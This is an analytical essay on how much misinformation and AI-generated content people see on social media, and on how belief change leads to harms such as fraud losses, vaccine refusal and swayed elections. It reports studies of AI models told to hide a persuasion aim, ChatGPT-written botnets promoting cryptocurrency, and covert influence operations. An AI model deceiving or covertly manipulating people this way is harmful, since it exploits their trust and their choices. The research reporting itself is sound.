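In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) measured exposure on a much larger scale, using data on all American adults active on the two platforms. They counted content from pages, groups, accounts and websites that had repeatedly published misinformation. According to the University of Technology Sydney's article *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), these sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% of what the median Instagram user saw. About 53 million Facebook accounts, or 23% of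 users, received nearly 80% of the content from these sources.

The average account in that 23% saw about 13 times as much as the average account outside it. The gap is large but far smaller than on Twitter in 2016, and 53 million accounts is too many to call a fringe. The two measurements cover different platforms and years and use different lists of sources, so they don't show that exposure has spread.

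A small share can still add up to many videos. *SILC* (2026), a paper on video delivery, collected the viewing histories of 100 TikTok users, who saw an average of 332 videos a day. If 1.1% of those came from untrustworthy sources, the same share as on Facebook, a user would see three or four a day and over 100 a month.

Estimates also depend on what researchers count. A consortium of European fact-checkers measured misinformation on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. According to PPC Land's *TikTok leads platforms in misinformation exposure, new EU study reveals*, about 20% of the TikTok posts that users saw on health, climate change, migration and similar topics were misleading or false. That figure covers only posts on those topics, so it isn't directly comparable to the American 1.1%. If such posts made up 5% of a feed, the misleading or false ones would make up 1% of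 the feed. The American figure counts sources instead of posts, so it leaves out false claims by ordinary accounts.

Covert accounts can reach many people, even if most of those people see little of the accounts' content. During the 2020 American elections, 49 deceptive networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, about 15% of the platform's active American adults. Three of the networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached, partly because unaffiliated accounts reshared their posts.

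These concentration figures probably understate the importance of wide reach. Based on Hassan and Barber's results, someone who sees a claim once gains about half as much belief in it as someone who sees it 27 times, even though the second person's exposure is 27 times as high when measured by number of posts.

### Does seeing less of it help?

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also ran an experiment during the 2020 election. The platforms cut content from untrustworthy sources in consenting users' feeds by about 70%. More than 15,000 people took part for three months, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), a trade-press report. The change had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in the mainstream media or political polarisation, even among people who had previously seen the most of this content.

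This is some of the best evidence because the researchers randomly changed what people saw on a live platform. It suggests that removing such content mid-campaign won't quickly change people's minds. It is weaker evidence that the content never had an effect, since participants had already been using the platforms for years.

If people have already seen a claim many times, an experiment that reduces their exposure would have only a small effect to detect. Suppose someone had seen a claim ten times before the experiment, and would see it ten more times in an ordinary feed or three more times in a cleaned one. Fazio and colleagues estimate that belief rises by 0.25 points per unit of the natural logarithm of the number of views. By that rough calculation, belief would differ between the two feeds by 0.25 × ln(20/13), or about 0.11 points, because most of the effect of repetition would have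 happened before the experiment began.

Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, studied ordinary use instead. He combined tracking data on people's online activity with two large American surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly, one during the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, which makes large effects on the average user unlikely. But, like a headline quiz, this measure would not detect an effect of repetition that raised belief in true and false claims alike.

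### How much of a feed does AI write?

The American data on untrustworthy sources come from 2020, before language models were in wide use. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites crowdsourced data from Reddit in which AI-generated pictures made up less than 0.5% of image posts as late as 2023. By August 2026, about a quarter of the web pages that software can collect contained AI-generated text, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

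The share of web pages with AI content is a poor guide to what people see, because a page may have no readers. HWSW's *Hiába több az AI-tartalom, ha a figyelmünk korlátozott* ("More AI content is no use if our attention is limited"), a 2026 article in Hungarian, reports that AI content makes up as much as 44% of uploads on some platforms but a much smaller share of what people play.

Companies that sell AI detectors have some of the best data on what people see, because their browser extensions scan posts as users scroll. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports results from one such company, GPTZero, for July to October 2026. The video-editing company Kapwing examined 10,742 TikTok videos, and its results appear in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026).

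| Where | Share that the company classed as AI-generated | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% | Users of GPTZero's extension |
| Facebook | 25% | Users of GPTZero's extension |
| X | 13% | Users of GPTZero's extension |
| Reddit, YouTube | about 5% each | Users of GPTZero's extension |
| TikTok | 59% (low-quality AI videos only) | New accounts |

Pangram, another detector company, also flagged the most AI content on LinkedIn. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* (2026) reports that LinkedIn supplied a third of the posts Pangram scanned and 62% of those it flagged. A LinkedIn post was therefore about three times as likely to be flagged as a post on the other four platforms. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* explains that Pangram's users had opted in to sharing their browsing results. 404 Media also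 discloses that Pangram used to advertise with it.

People who install an AI detector are unlikely to be typical users, and detector companies benefit from alarming figures. Detectors also make mistakes, which matter most where AI content is rare. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of human posts, errors would account for about two percentage points of Reddit's 5%, compared with about one point of LinkedIn's 42%.

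None of these figures measures how much bots post or how much of the content is false. A detector can't tell a bot's post from one that a job-seeker polished with a chatbot, and most AI-written posts on LinkedIn are presumably harmless. Neither detector company reports how often people see false AI-generated claims or how often they see the same one, which would be the useful figures for predicting harm.

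There is more evidence about who posts AI content. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) compared the fifth of users whose posts looked most AI-written with the fifth whose posts looked least so (21,394 people in each group). The first group posted more often, wrote longer posts and more often asked readers to respond. When a user's post looked more AI-written than their others, it tended to get more reactions and comments. Since many platforms show popular posts to more people, AI-assisted posts may reach more readers than their number suggests.

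A small number of accounts may also produce much of the AI video on TikTok. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes accounts that post many such videos, apparently to go viral and make money, while ordinary users seldom post them. Four of the 30 most viewed videos in one of its TikTok datasets were low-quality AI content. One account switched to repeatedly posting the same kind of synthetic weight-loss advert, so a viewer who followed it would see similar claims many times, much as participants do in experiments on repetition.

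### Age, political interest and time online

Grinberg and colleagues found that the people most engaged with fake news in 2016 tended to be older, conservative and very interested in political news. The deceptive networks of 2020 also reached people who were older and more conservative than other users, spent more time on Facebook and saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Laboratory results are mixed on whether repetition affects older people more. If older people are at extra risk on these platforms, it is probably more because of what they see than how they respond to it.

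This pattern may not hold for AI-generated content. A teenager who uses TikTok heavily could see far more of it than a pensioner who checks Facebook once a day. But an older person who mostly uses Facebook may see more than a younger one who mostly uses Reddit, since GPTZero flagged posts on Facebook about five times as often as on Reddit. Which age group sees more depends on how each divides its time between platforms, which the detector data don't show.

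Political interest raises exposure but may reduce its effect, since persuasion requires people both to receive a message and to accept it. Velez and colleagues note that the most politically engaged people are likely to raise politics with a chatbot, but their views tend to be the hardest to change. Only about 0.7% of the conversations on the researchers' platform concerned the 2026 midterms, even though the participants were more politically active than average, with 83% having voted in 2024 compared with 72% of registered voters in the three states.

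If the people who see the most of this content are also the hardest to persuade, a prediction based on exposure alone will overestimate their risk and underestimate it for people who rarely see political content and haven't made up their minds.

People who spend more time online see more posts of every kind, so they see more false ones even if the mix in their feeds is the same. Time online may therefore partly explain the link with untrustworthy sources.

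### What recommendation systems add

Budak and colleagues dispute the idea that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to false and inflammatory content, and point instead to people who seek it out. If they are right, a person's choices predict their exposure better than the platform's design does.

However, feeds have come to depend less on whom users choose to follow. *Revealed* (2026), a report by the British think tank IPPR, looked at the top four posts in users' feeds on five platforms. Only 18% came from people the user knew, and over a third came from strangers. The AI videos that Kapwing's new TikTok account received also reflect the platform's starting recommendations more than a user's taste, because a new account has no viewing history.

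*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) tested how much the algorithm changes what people see on X by having AI agents browse the site as users with different politics. The algorithmic "For You" feed contained more political, polarising and toxic content. Right-leaning posts were about 22% more common for left-leaning users and 25% more common for right-leaning users, and left-leaning posts were 17% less common for right-leaning users.

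These changes, including the 25% increase, are small compared with the roughly thirteenfold gap between people on Facebook. However, the audit measured political slant and tone, not whether users saw the same false claim repeatedly.

Outsiders can't easily measure how often someone sees a claim. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) says that most of what people see on Facebook is "uniquely personalized" and that the most viewed posts make up only a small part of all views. Two users may therefore see the same claim equally often in different posts, so counting the views of one post would miss most of the repetition.

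### Multiplying exposure by effect

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose repetition leads Ines to accept 10% of the false claims she would otherwise reject, and leads Paul to accept 5%. Ines is twice as susceptible as Paul. In a month, Ines repeatedly sees 2 false claims and Paul repeatedly sees 200. The expected number of extra false beliefs is the number of claims multiplied by the chance of accepting each:

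Ines: 2 × 0.10 = 0.2

Paul: 200 × 0.05 = 10

Paul ends up with 50 times as many extra false beliefs as Ines, although she is twice as susceptible and a perfect test of susceptibility would identify her as the one at risk. The difference in their susceptibility has almost no influence on who is worse off.

The result changes if the extra exposures all repeat one claim, because each repetition then adds less belief than the last. Suppose belief in a claim rises by s × ln(1 + n) points after n exposures, where s is the person's susceptibility. If s is 0.50 for Ines and 0.25 for Paul, Ines gains 0.55 points after 2 exposures and Paul gains 1.33 after 200. Paul's gain is still larger, but it is about 2.4 times Ines's instead of 50 times.

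How much susceptibility matters therefore depends on how large the gap in exposure is and on whether people see many claims or the same one. If the logarithms of susceptibility and exposure vary independently, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from susceptibility is roughly

(ln S)² / ((ln S)² + (ln E)²)

where S is how many times more susceptible a person one standard deviation above average is than a person one standard deviation below it. E is the corresponding ratio for the effect of exposure. With S = 2, the shares are:

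| Gap in exposure | Every exposure is a different claim | Every exposure repeats one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold (2 against 200) | 2% | 16% |
| Thirteenfold (3 against 39) | 7% | 33% |

Susceptibility could therefore matter a lot for a campaign that repeats one claim to a broad audience, but very little for general differences in how much falsehood people see. A twofold difference is also probably too high for beliefs held a week later, because differences between people in the laboratory seem to shrink with delay.

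The formula assumes that susceptible people don't see more of this content than others. If they do, susceptibility and exposure would compound each other, and a susceptibility test would be more useful. As with the deepfake survey, heavy exposure can be a result of belief as well as a cause.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the American midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle, and about 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The Republicans lost badly, though these elections would have been a good place to see AI persuasion if it worked in real life as it does in experiments.

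Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues from this and other evidence that we can learn little about the real world from the experiments. If AI ads had moved voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Covert campaigns looked no stronger. In OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some operations OpenAI has documented used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

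Tadepalli's explanation is that people in experiments have volunteered their attention, while voters and social media users can ignore a message. Figures on campaign chatbots support this. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns used chatbots to text voters and that the chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. But Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the voters who received texts replied, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

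These numbers put a rough limit on what such a campaign could achieve. Suppose the people who replied shifted their votes by 21 percentage points, as much as people shifted their views on basic income in the open conversation with Velez and colleagues' chatbot. The average shift across all the voters texted would then be 0.017 × 21, or about 0.36 points. The real effect would almost certainly be smaller, since people have firmer views on candidates than on basic income. Even a 0.36-point shift would decide only a very close race.

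The argument from the polls is less convincing. Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, and such an error would hide a one-point gain from AI ads. Polls of people who had already seen the ads would also reflect any effect, so the ads could work without producing a surprise on election day. And nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads.

AI-generated ads are also a poor test of the kind of AI persuasion studied in the experiments, because a video doesn't answer a viewer's objections or offer dozens of facts on request. Ordinary campaign ads had small effects in earlier experiments, so small effects from AI-made ones would not be surprising.

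Another reply is that campaigns haven't yet learned to use the technology. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, quotes Republican strategists who say they still have much to try. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, adds that data AI companies gathered in this cycle will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. This is less worrying than it sounds, since personalising conversations added little to their persuasive effect in most experiments. An increase in the number of conversations would matter more, and Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, expects campaigns to use chatbots increasingly.

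It is also hard to judge the influence of covert accounts by looking for them. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that posted in favour of letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. But people are bad at recognising bots, and a reader persuaded by a fake account wouldn't remember it as fake. OpenAI can report only on operations it detects, and its first report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. Bode and Groome describe a meeting of researchers just before the midterms and say that basic questions about the technology's effectiveness remain open (*What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 2026).

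The election results are strong evidence against large effects on the average voter, but they don't rule out large effects on a small group. If a campaign had moved only 1% of voters by 20 points each, the average would have shifted by 0.2 points, too little for any poll to detect. A small share of users has tended to see most of the false content on platforms, so an effect on them could be large without changing national figures noticeably.

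## When does a changed belief become a harm, and to whom?

A change in belief too small for a poll to detect can ruin someone, while a large change can do no harm. Suppose Rosa and Tom both see posts for a fake investment platform, and each would send money only if they rated its promises at 5.5 or higher on a seven-point truth scale. If their ratings follow the earlier example, repetition moves Rosa from 4 to 5, so she keeps her money. Tom starts at 6 and invests the first time he sees the posts. Repetition causes neither of them a loss, even though it raises Rosa's rating by a full point and Tom is at risk from the scam.

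Nadia starts at 5.3 and gains 0.3, less than a third of Rosa's gain, but this takes her past the threshold for acting. How much she then loses depends on her savings. A person's starting point, threshold for acting and savings can therefore matter as much as how much repetition changes their belief. Researchers have studied several of the steps between a rating and a loss, though rarely in the same people.

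### Passing a claim on

Sharing a claim is the easiest way to act on it. In *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, Vellani, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether seeing a claim once makes people more willing to share it. Their 160 participants read 30 health statements for six seconds each, including the false claim that better health requires cutting out sugar entirely. They then went through those statements and 30 new ones twice, once to rate how true each was and once to rate how much they wanted to share it with people who might do a similar task the next day.

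| Average rating, 1 to 100 | New | Seen once before |
|---|---|---|
| False statements: how true | 39.6 | 44.0 |
| False statements: willingness to share | 25.8 | 27.8 |
| True statements: how true | 73.8 | 77.0 |
| True statements: willingness to share | 51.9 | 53.9 |

Repetition made people 2 points more willing to share a falsehood, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. By comparison, they were 26 points more willing to share true statements than false ones. A second experiment, in which 100 people imagined running a Twitter account about general knowledge, gave similar results.

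The extra willingness to share seems to come from the extra belief. Each extra point of perceived truth went with 0.62 points more willingness to share, which is enough to account for the whole rise. The evidence for this link is weaker, because Vellani and colleagues assigned repetition at random but could not assign belief. About half of the participants had also just rated every statement for truth, which probably made them care more about accuracy than people do when scrolling, and nobody had to share a claim with their own friends. Vellani and colleagues mention that earlier studies of political claims had mixed results, perhaps because people share political posts to show which side they are on.

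A two-point rise in willingness to share, from 25.8 to 27.8, could still matter in a long chain of shares. If each reader of a claim passes it on to r new readers on average, one original reader leads to 1/(1 − r) readers in total, as long as r is below 1. Suppose that everyone in the chain has seen the claim once before and that this makes them about 8% more likely to share it. The total then rises from 2 readers to about 2.2 if r was 0.5, and from 10 to about 33 if r was 0.9. These numbers are only an illustration, because stated willingness is a rough guide to real sharing. But a small average effect can do real damage when r is already close to 1, and much of that damage would fall on later readers.

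### Believing it more and minding it less

Repetition can also change how morally wrong something seems. Effron and Raj (2020), in *Misinformation and Morality*, found that people who had already seen a fake headline thought it less unethical to publish and share, even when it was labeled false and they didn't believe it. Truth ratings wouldn't detect this change, because someone could become more willing to forward a story without believing it any more than before.

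Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) sent Americans text messages describing corporate misdeeds, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, people rated the misdeeds they had read about repeatedly as truer than new ones, but less unethical. Repeating a false accusation against a company therefore convinces more people that it did wrong, while making each of them mind a little less.

Experiments on the illusory truth effect nearly always measure only how true people rate a claim, and there seems to be little or no direct evidence on whether repeating a claim changes how people vote, which treatments they accept or what they buy. Advertisers measure whether repeated adverts sell more, but extra sales don't show that anyone believed a claim, since people may buy a brand because they remember its name.

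### Getting people to act

Research on AI persuasion has gone further than research on repetition because some experiments have measured real decisions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs, and were instructed not to reveal this aim. A control group instead chatted with a model about a neutral topic. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates.

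The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Attitudes moved much less, with support for the petition rising by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

The strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Models that concentrated on facts about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes, as in earlier experiments, but they raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies in the second experiment. Models that could combine all the strategies, including asking for a small commitment and helping people plan when to act, raised it by 23.7 points.

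Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that effects on attitudes and on actions are uncorrelated. In their first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence that there is no link. The correlation is also across types of conversation, so it doesn't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

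A separate analysis of individuals found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Most of the extra signers were therefore more like Tom than Rosa in the earlier example, since they already agreed and needed only a nudge. An experimenter who measured attitude change to find susceptible people would have picked out the wrong group.

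*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports an experiment in which 2,888 people could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Some had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. When people had a new chance to donate four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

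Fading effects are reassuring about lasting changes in public opinion, but much less so about payments, because a person needs to be convinced only until the money has gone. Both experiments used good causes, paid people for their attention and asked for no more than a signature or a few pence. Those are much smaller decisions than refusing a vaccine, which Hackenburg and colleagues list among the behaviours still to test, or handing over a pension.

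### Bots that sell cryptocurrency, and pictures that collect prayers

Fake accounts are directly useful to fraudsters. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a Twitter network whose most common hashtags were mostly about cryptocurrency. According to a summary by the Observatory on Social Media, a research centre at Indiana University, over a thousand fake accounts used ChatGPT to write posts, added stolen images, and replied to and reposted one another. The posts promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. Detectors of AI-written text could not tell these accounts from human ones, but their coordinated behaviour revealed them.

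Such a network combines repetition with false agreement, because a user who looks up a website finds many accounts already discussing it. But a description of the accounts can't show how many people saw the posts, visited the websites or lost money.

Other operators want attention rather than savings. *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook* (Dolan, 2026) describes Márk Miskolczi's study of 12 Facebook pages that used AI-generated pictures to attract clicks. The pictures typically showed elderly couples celebrating anniversaries or children whose birthdays everyone had ignored. Miskolczi collected 11,547 comments on 146 of these pictures and removed about a fifth because they seemed to come from bots. Many of the rest were sincere blessings and encouragement for people who did not exist.

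Miskolczi thinks that familiar themes lower people's guard and that supportive comments persuade newcomers that a picture is real. He also argues that vulnerability is "situational rather than demographic", so that anyone may fall for such a picture in the wrong mood. His study can't establish that because it covers only people who commented, and working out who is more vulnerable requires comparing them with people who scrolled past.

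Most commenters lose only some time and perhaps some dignity, while the page earns money from advertising. Some may also come to distrust genuine pictures and stories.

### Who loses money, and how much

Fraud is one of the few areas where officials count the harm. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects complaints from the public. According to its *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, eight times as much as in 2020. Nearly 30% of the people who reported losing money to any scam said it had started on social media. Shopping scams were the most common kind, but fake investments caused more than half of the losses.

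Older people who report fraud are less likely than younger people to have lost money, but their losses are typically larger. To see who is at risk, we therefore need to consider separately how often people lose money and how much they lose. In *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, 51% of fraud reports from people aged 19 and under involved a loss, compared with 21% of those from people aged 80 and over. The typical loss was $189 for the younger group and $1,650 for the older group.

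| Age | Share of loss reports that began on social media, 2025 | Median loss to all scams, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 40% | $417 (people in their 20s) |
| 30–59 | 32% | – |
| 60–69 | 29% | – |
| 70–79 | 23% | $1,000 |
| 80 and over | 14% | $1,650 |

The share of reports that involve a loss can differ from the share of people who lose money. If older people report scams they avoided, while younger people report only those that cost them money, older people will look harder to fool than they are. Fletcher (2025), in *FTC Data Insights*, also shows that the pattern depends on the type of scam, with adults under 60 much more likely than older adults to report losses to online shopping, job and investment scams.

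People aged 60 and over reported losing $1.06 billion to investment scams in 2025, 42% more than the year before, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). Their reported losses to all fraud were about $3 billion, across some 123,000 reports.

A small share of victims accounts for most of the fraud losses that older Americans report. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that 6% of older victims lost $100,000 or more, and these 6,769 people suffered 70% of the losses. That works out at about $310,000 each, compared with an average of less than $8,000 for the other 94%. Even the smaller average is higher than most reported losses, which are under $1,000, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026).

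The true totals are probably much higher than the reported ones. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If older victims reported at that rate whatever the size of their loss, $3 billion in reported losses would imply about $63 billion in actual losses. But people may well be more likely to report losing their life savings than losing $50 on shoes, which would make the total smaller. The FTC estimates that older Americans lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) quotes the agency's admission that under-reporting of large losses "is not well understood".

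The figures also don't show how much of this fraud involved AI. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost Americans $6.3 billion in 2025, about 4% of its $148.2 billion estimate for online scams and crimes. Victims often can't tell who or what wrote to them, so any such estimate probably misses cases.

### Do the victims fit a profile from repetition research?

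Complaints record people's ages but not their need for closure or how much repetition sways them, so age is the only one of these traits we can compare. Ye and colleagues note that researchers have found the illusory truth effect in people from 5 to 80 years old, and findings are mixed on whether it grows or shrinks in later life. Those results give no reason to expect the median loss to be more than twice as high for people in their 70s as for people in their 20s.

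Wealth is a simpler explanation for older victims' larger losses. Novak points out that Americans aged 62 to 80 hold about 51% of the nation's wealth, and millennials only 11%. A scammer who takes everything gets more from a pensioner with a paid-off house than from a student. Similarly, younger victims are more likely to have met the scammer on social media, perhaps because they spend more time there.

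How much people lose to a scam also seems to depend on how it reaches them. Among Americans aged 60 and over in 2024, the median loss was $650 when the scam began on social media and $2,210 when it began with a phone call, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. Callers may also have chosen richer targets or run different kinds of scam.

Repetition might still help some scams work. The FTC describes WhatsApp groups where supposed investors share glowing testimonials, much like the groups of agreeing agents in the experiments on social pressure. But the same scams also send people to a realistic website that displays fake profits and may let them withdraw a small sum. Getting money back gives people a reason to trust the site, so they could fall for the scam without being unusually swayed by familiar claims. Some victims then lose more money to criminals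 who offer to recover the first loss, so having already lost money also puts people at risk.

Susceptibility could still be linked to harm within an age group. Among 70-year-olds with equal savings and the same online habits, for example, those whose belief rises most with repetition may lose money more often. To find out, researchers would have to give many people a repetition test and then track who lost money. If, hypothetically, 6% of high scorers and 4% of low scorers lost money within a year, the study would need about 3,700 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the test was unreliable. Nobody seems to have run such a study.

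### Harm to people who were never persuaded

In fraud, the person who believes the lie is usually the one who loses money, but others can be harmed too. The FTC warns that criminals may hack someone's account to deceive that person's friends, who trust the account's owner and don't know that someone else is using it. A widow who loses $310,000 may come to depend on children who would never have believed the caller. People whose pictures a botnet steals can be harmed without having read any of its posts.

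False claims about vaccines can also harm people who never believed them. Take a disease about as contagious as measles, where one case would infect about 15 others if nobody were immune, and assume that the vaccine protects everyone who gets it. In a town where 95% of people are vaccinated, each case infects 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 others on average, so outbreaks die out. Suppose a campaign of false claims leads another 3% of people to refuse the vaccine. Each case then infects 15 × 0.08 = 1.2 others on average, and an outbreak can grow.

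Eight people in every hundred are now unprotected, and only three of them believed the campaign. The other five include babies too young for the vaccine. If all eight are equally likely to be infected, five in eight cases will be people the campaign did not persuade. A platform with a perfect test of susceptibility could have found the three, and protecting them would also have protected the other five. But if the platform had used the test to predict who would fall ill, it would have missed most of the patients.

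There is no good evidence that repeated posts by bots have caused an outbreak, and the step from believing a claim about vaccines to refusing a vaccine is among the least studied. Doctors, schools and relatives also influence parents' decisions, and may stop a changed belief from leading to refusal.

Elections spread the consequences even more widely, because people whose votes didn't change also have to live under the elected government. Few voters would sit through the kind of conversation that shifted preferences between candidates in paid experiments, but very few people can decide a close race. If a candidate wins by 4,000 out of a million votes, just over 2,000 of her supporters, or 0.2% of voters, could reverse the result by switching sides.

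A campaign might not have to change anyone's opinion to win. Most of the extra signatures in the petition experiments came from people who already agreed. Those experiments did not test turnout, but if it works the same way, a campaign could win by getting 4,001 sympathisers of the losing side to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home. Their beliefs would not change, so no measure of belief would identify them.

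It is harder to say who counts as harmed by an election. Some of the 2,000 who switched may be happy with the new government, and the person who loses a benefit or a job under it may have voted against it. If a chatbot persuaded the switchers with accurate facts, many people would call that ordinary politics. If it used made-up claims, the switchers have a complaint even if they like the outcome, because someone deceived them about their own choice. Other voters would also have a complaint, including those who never saw a message.
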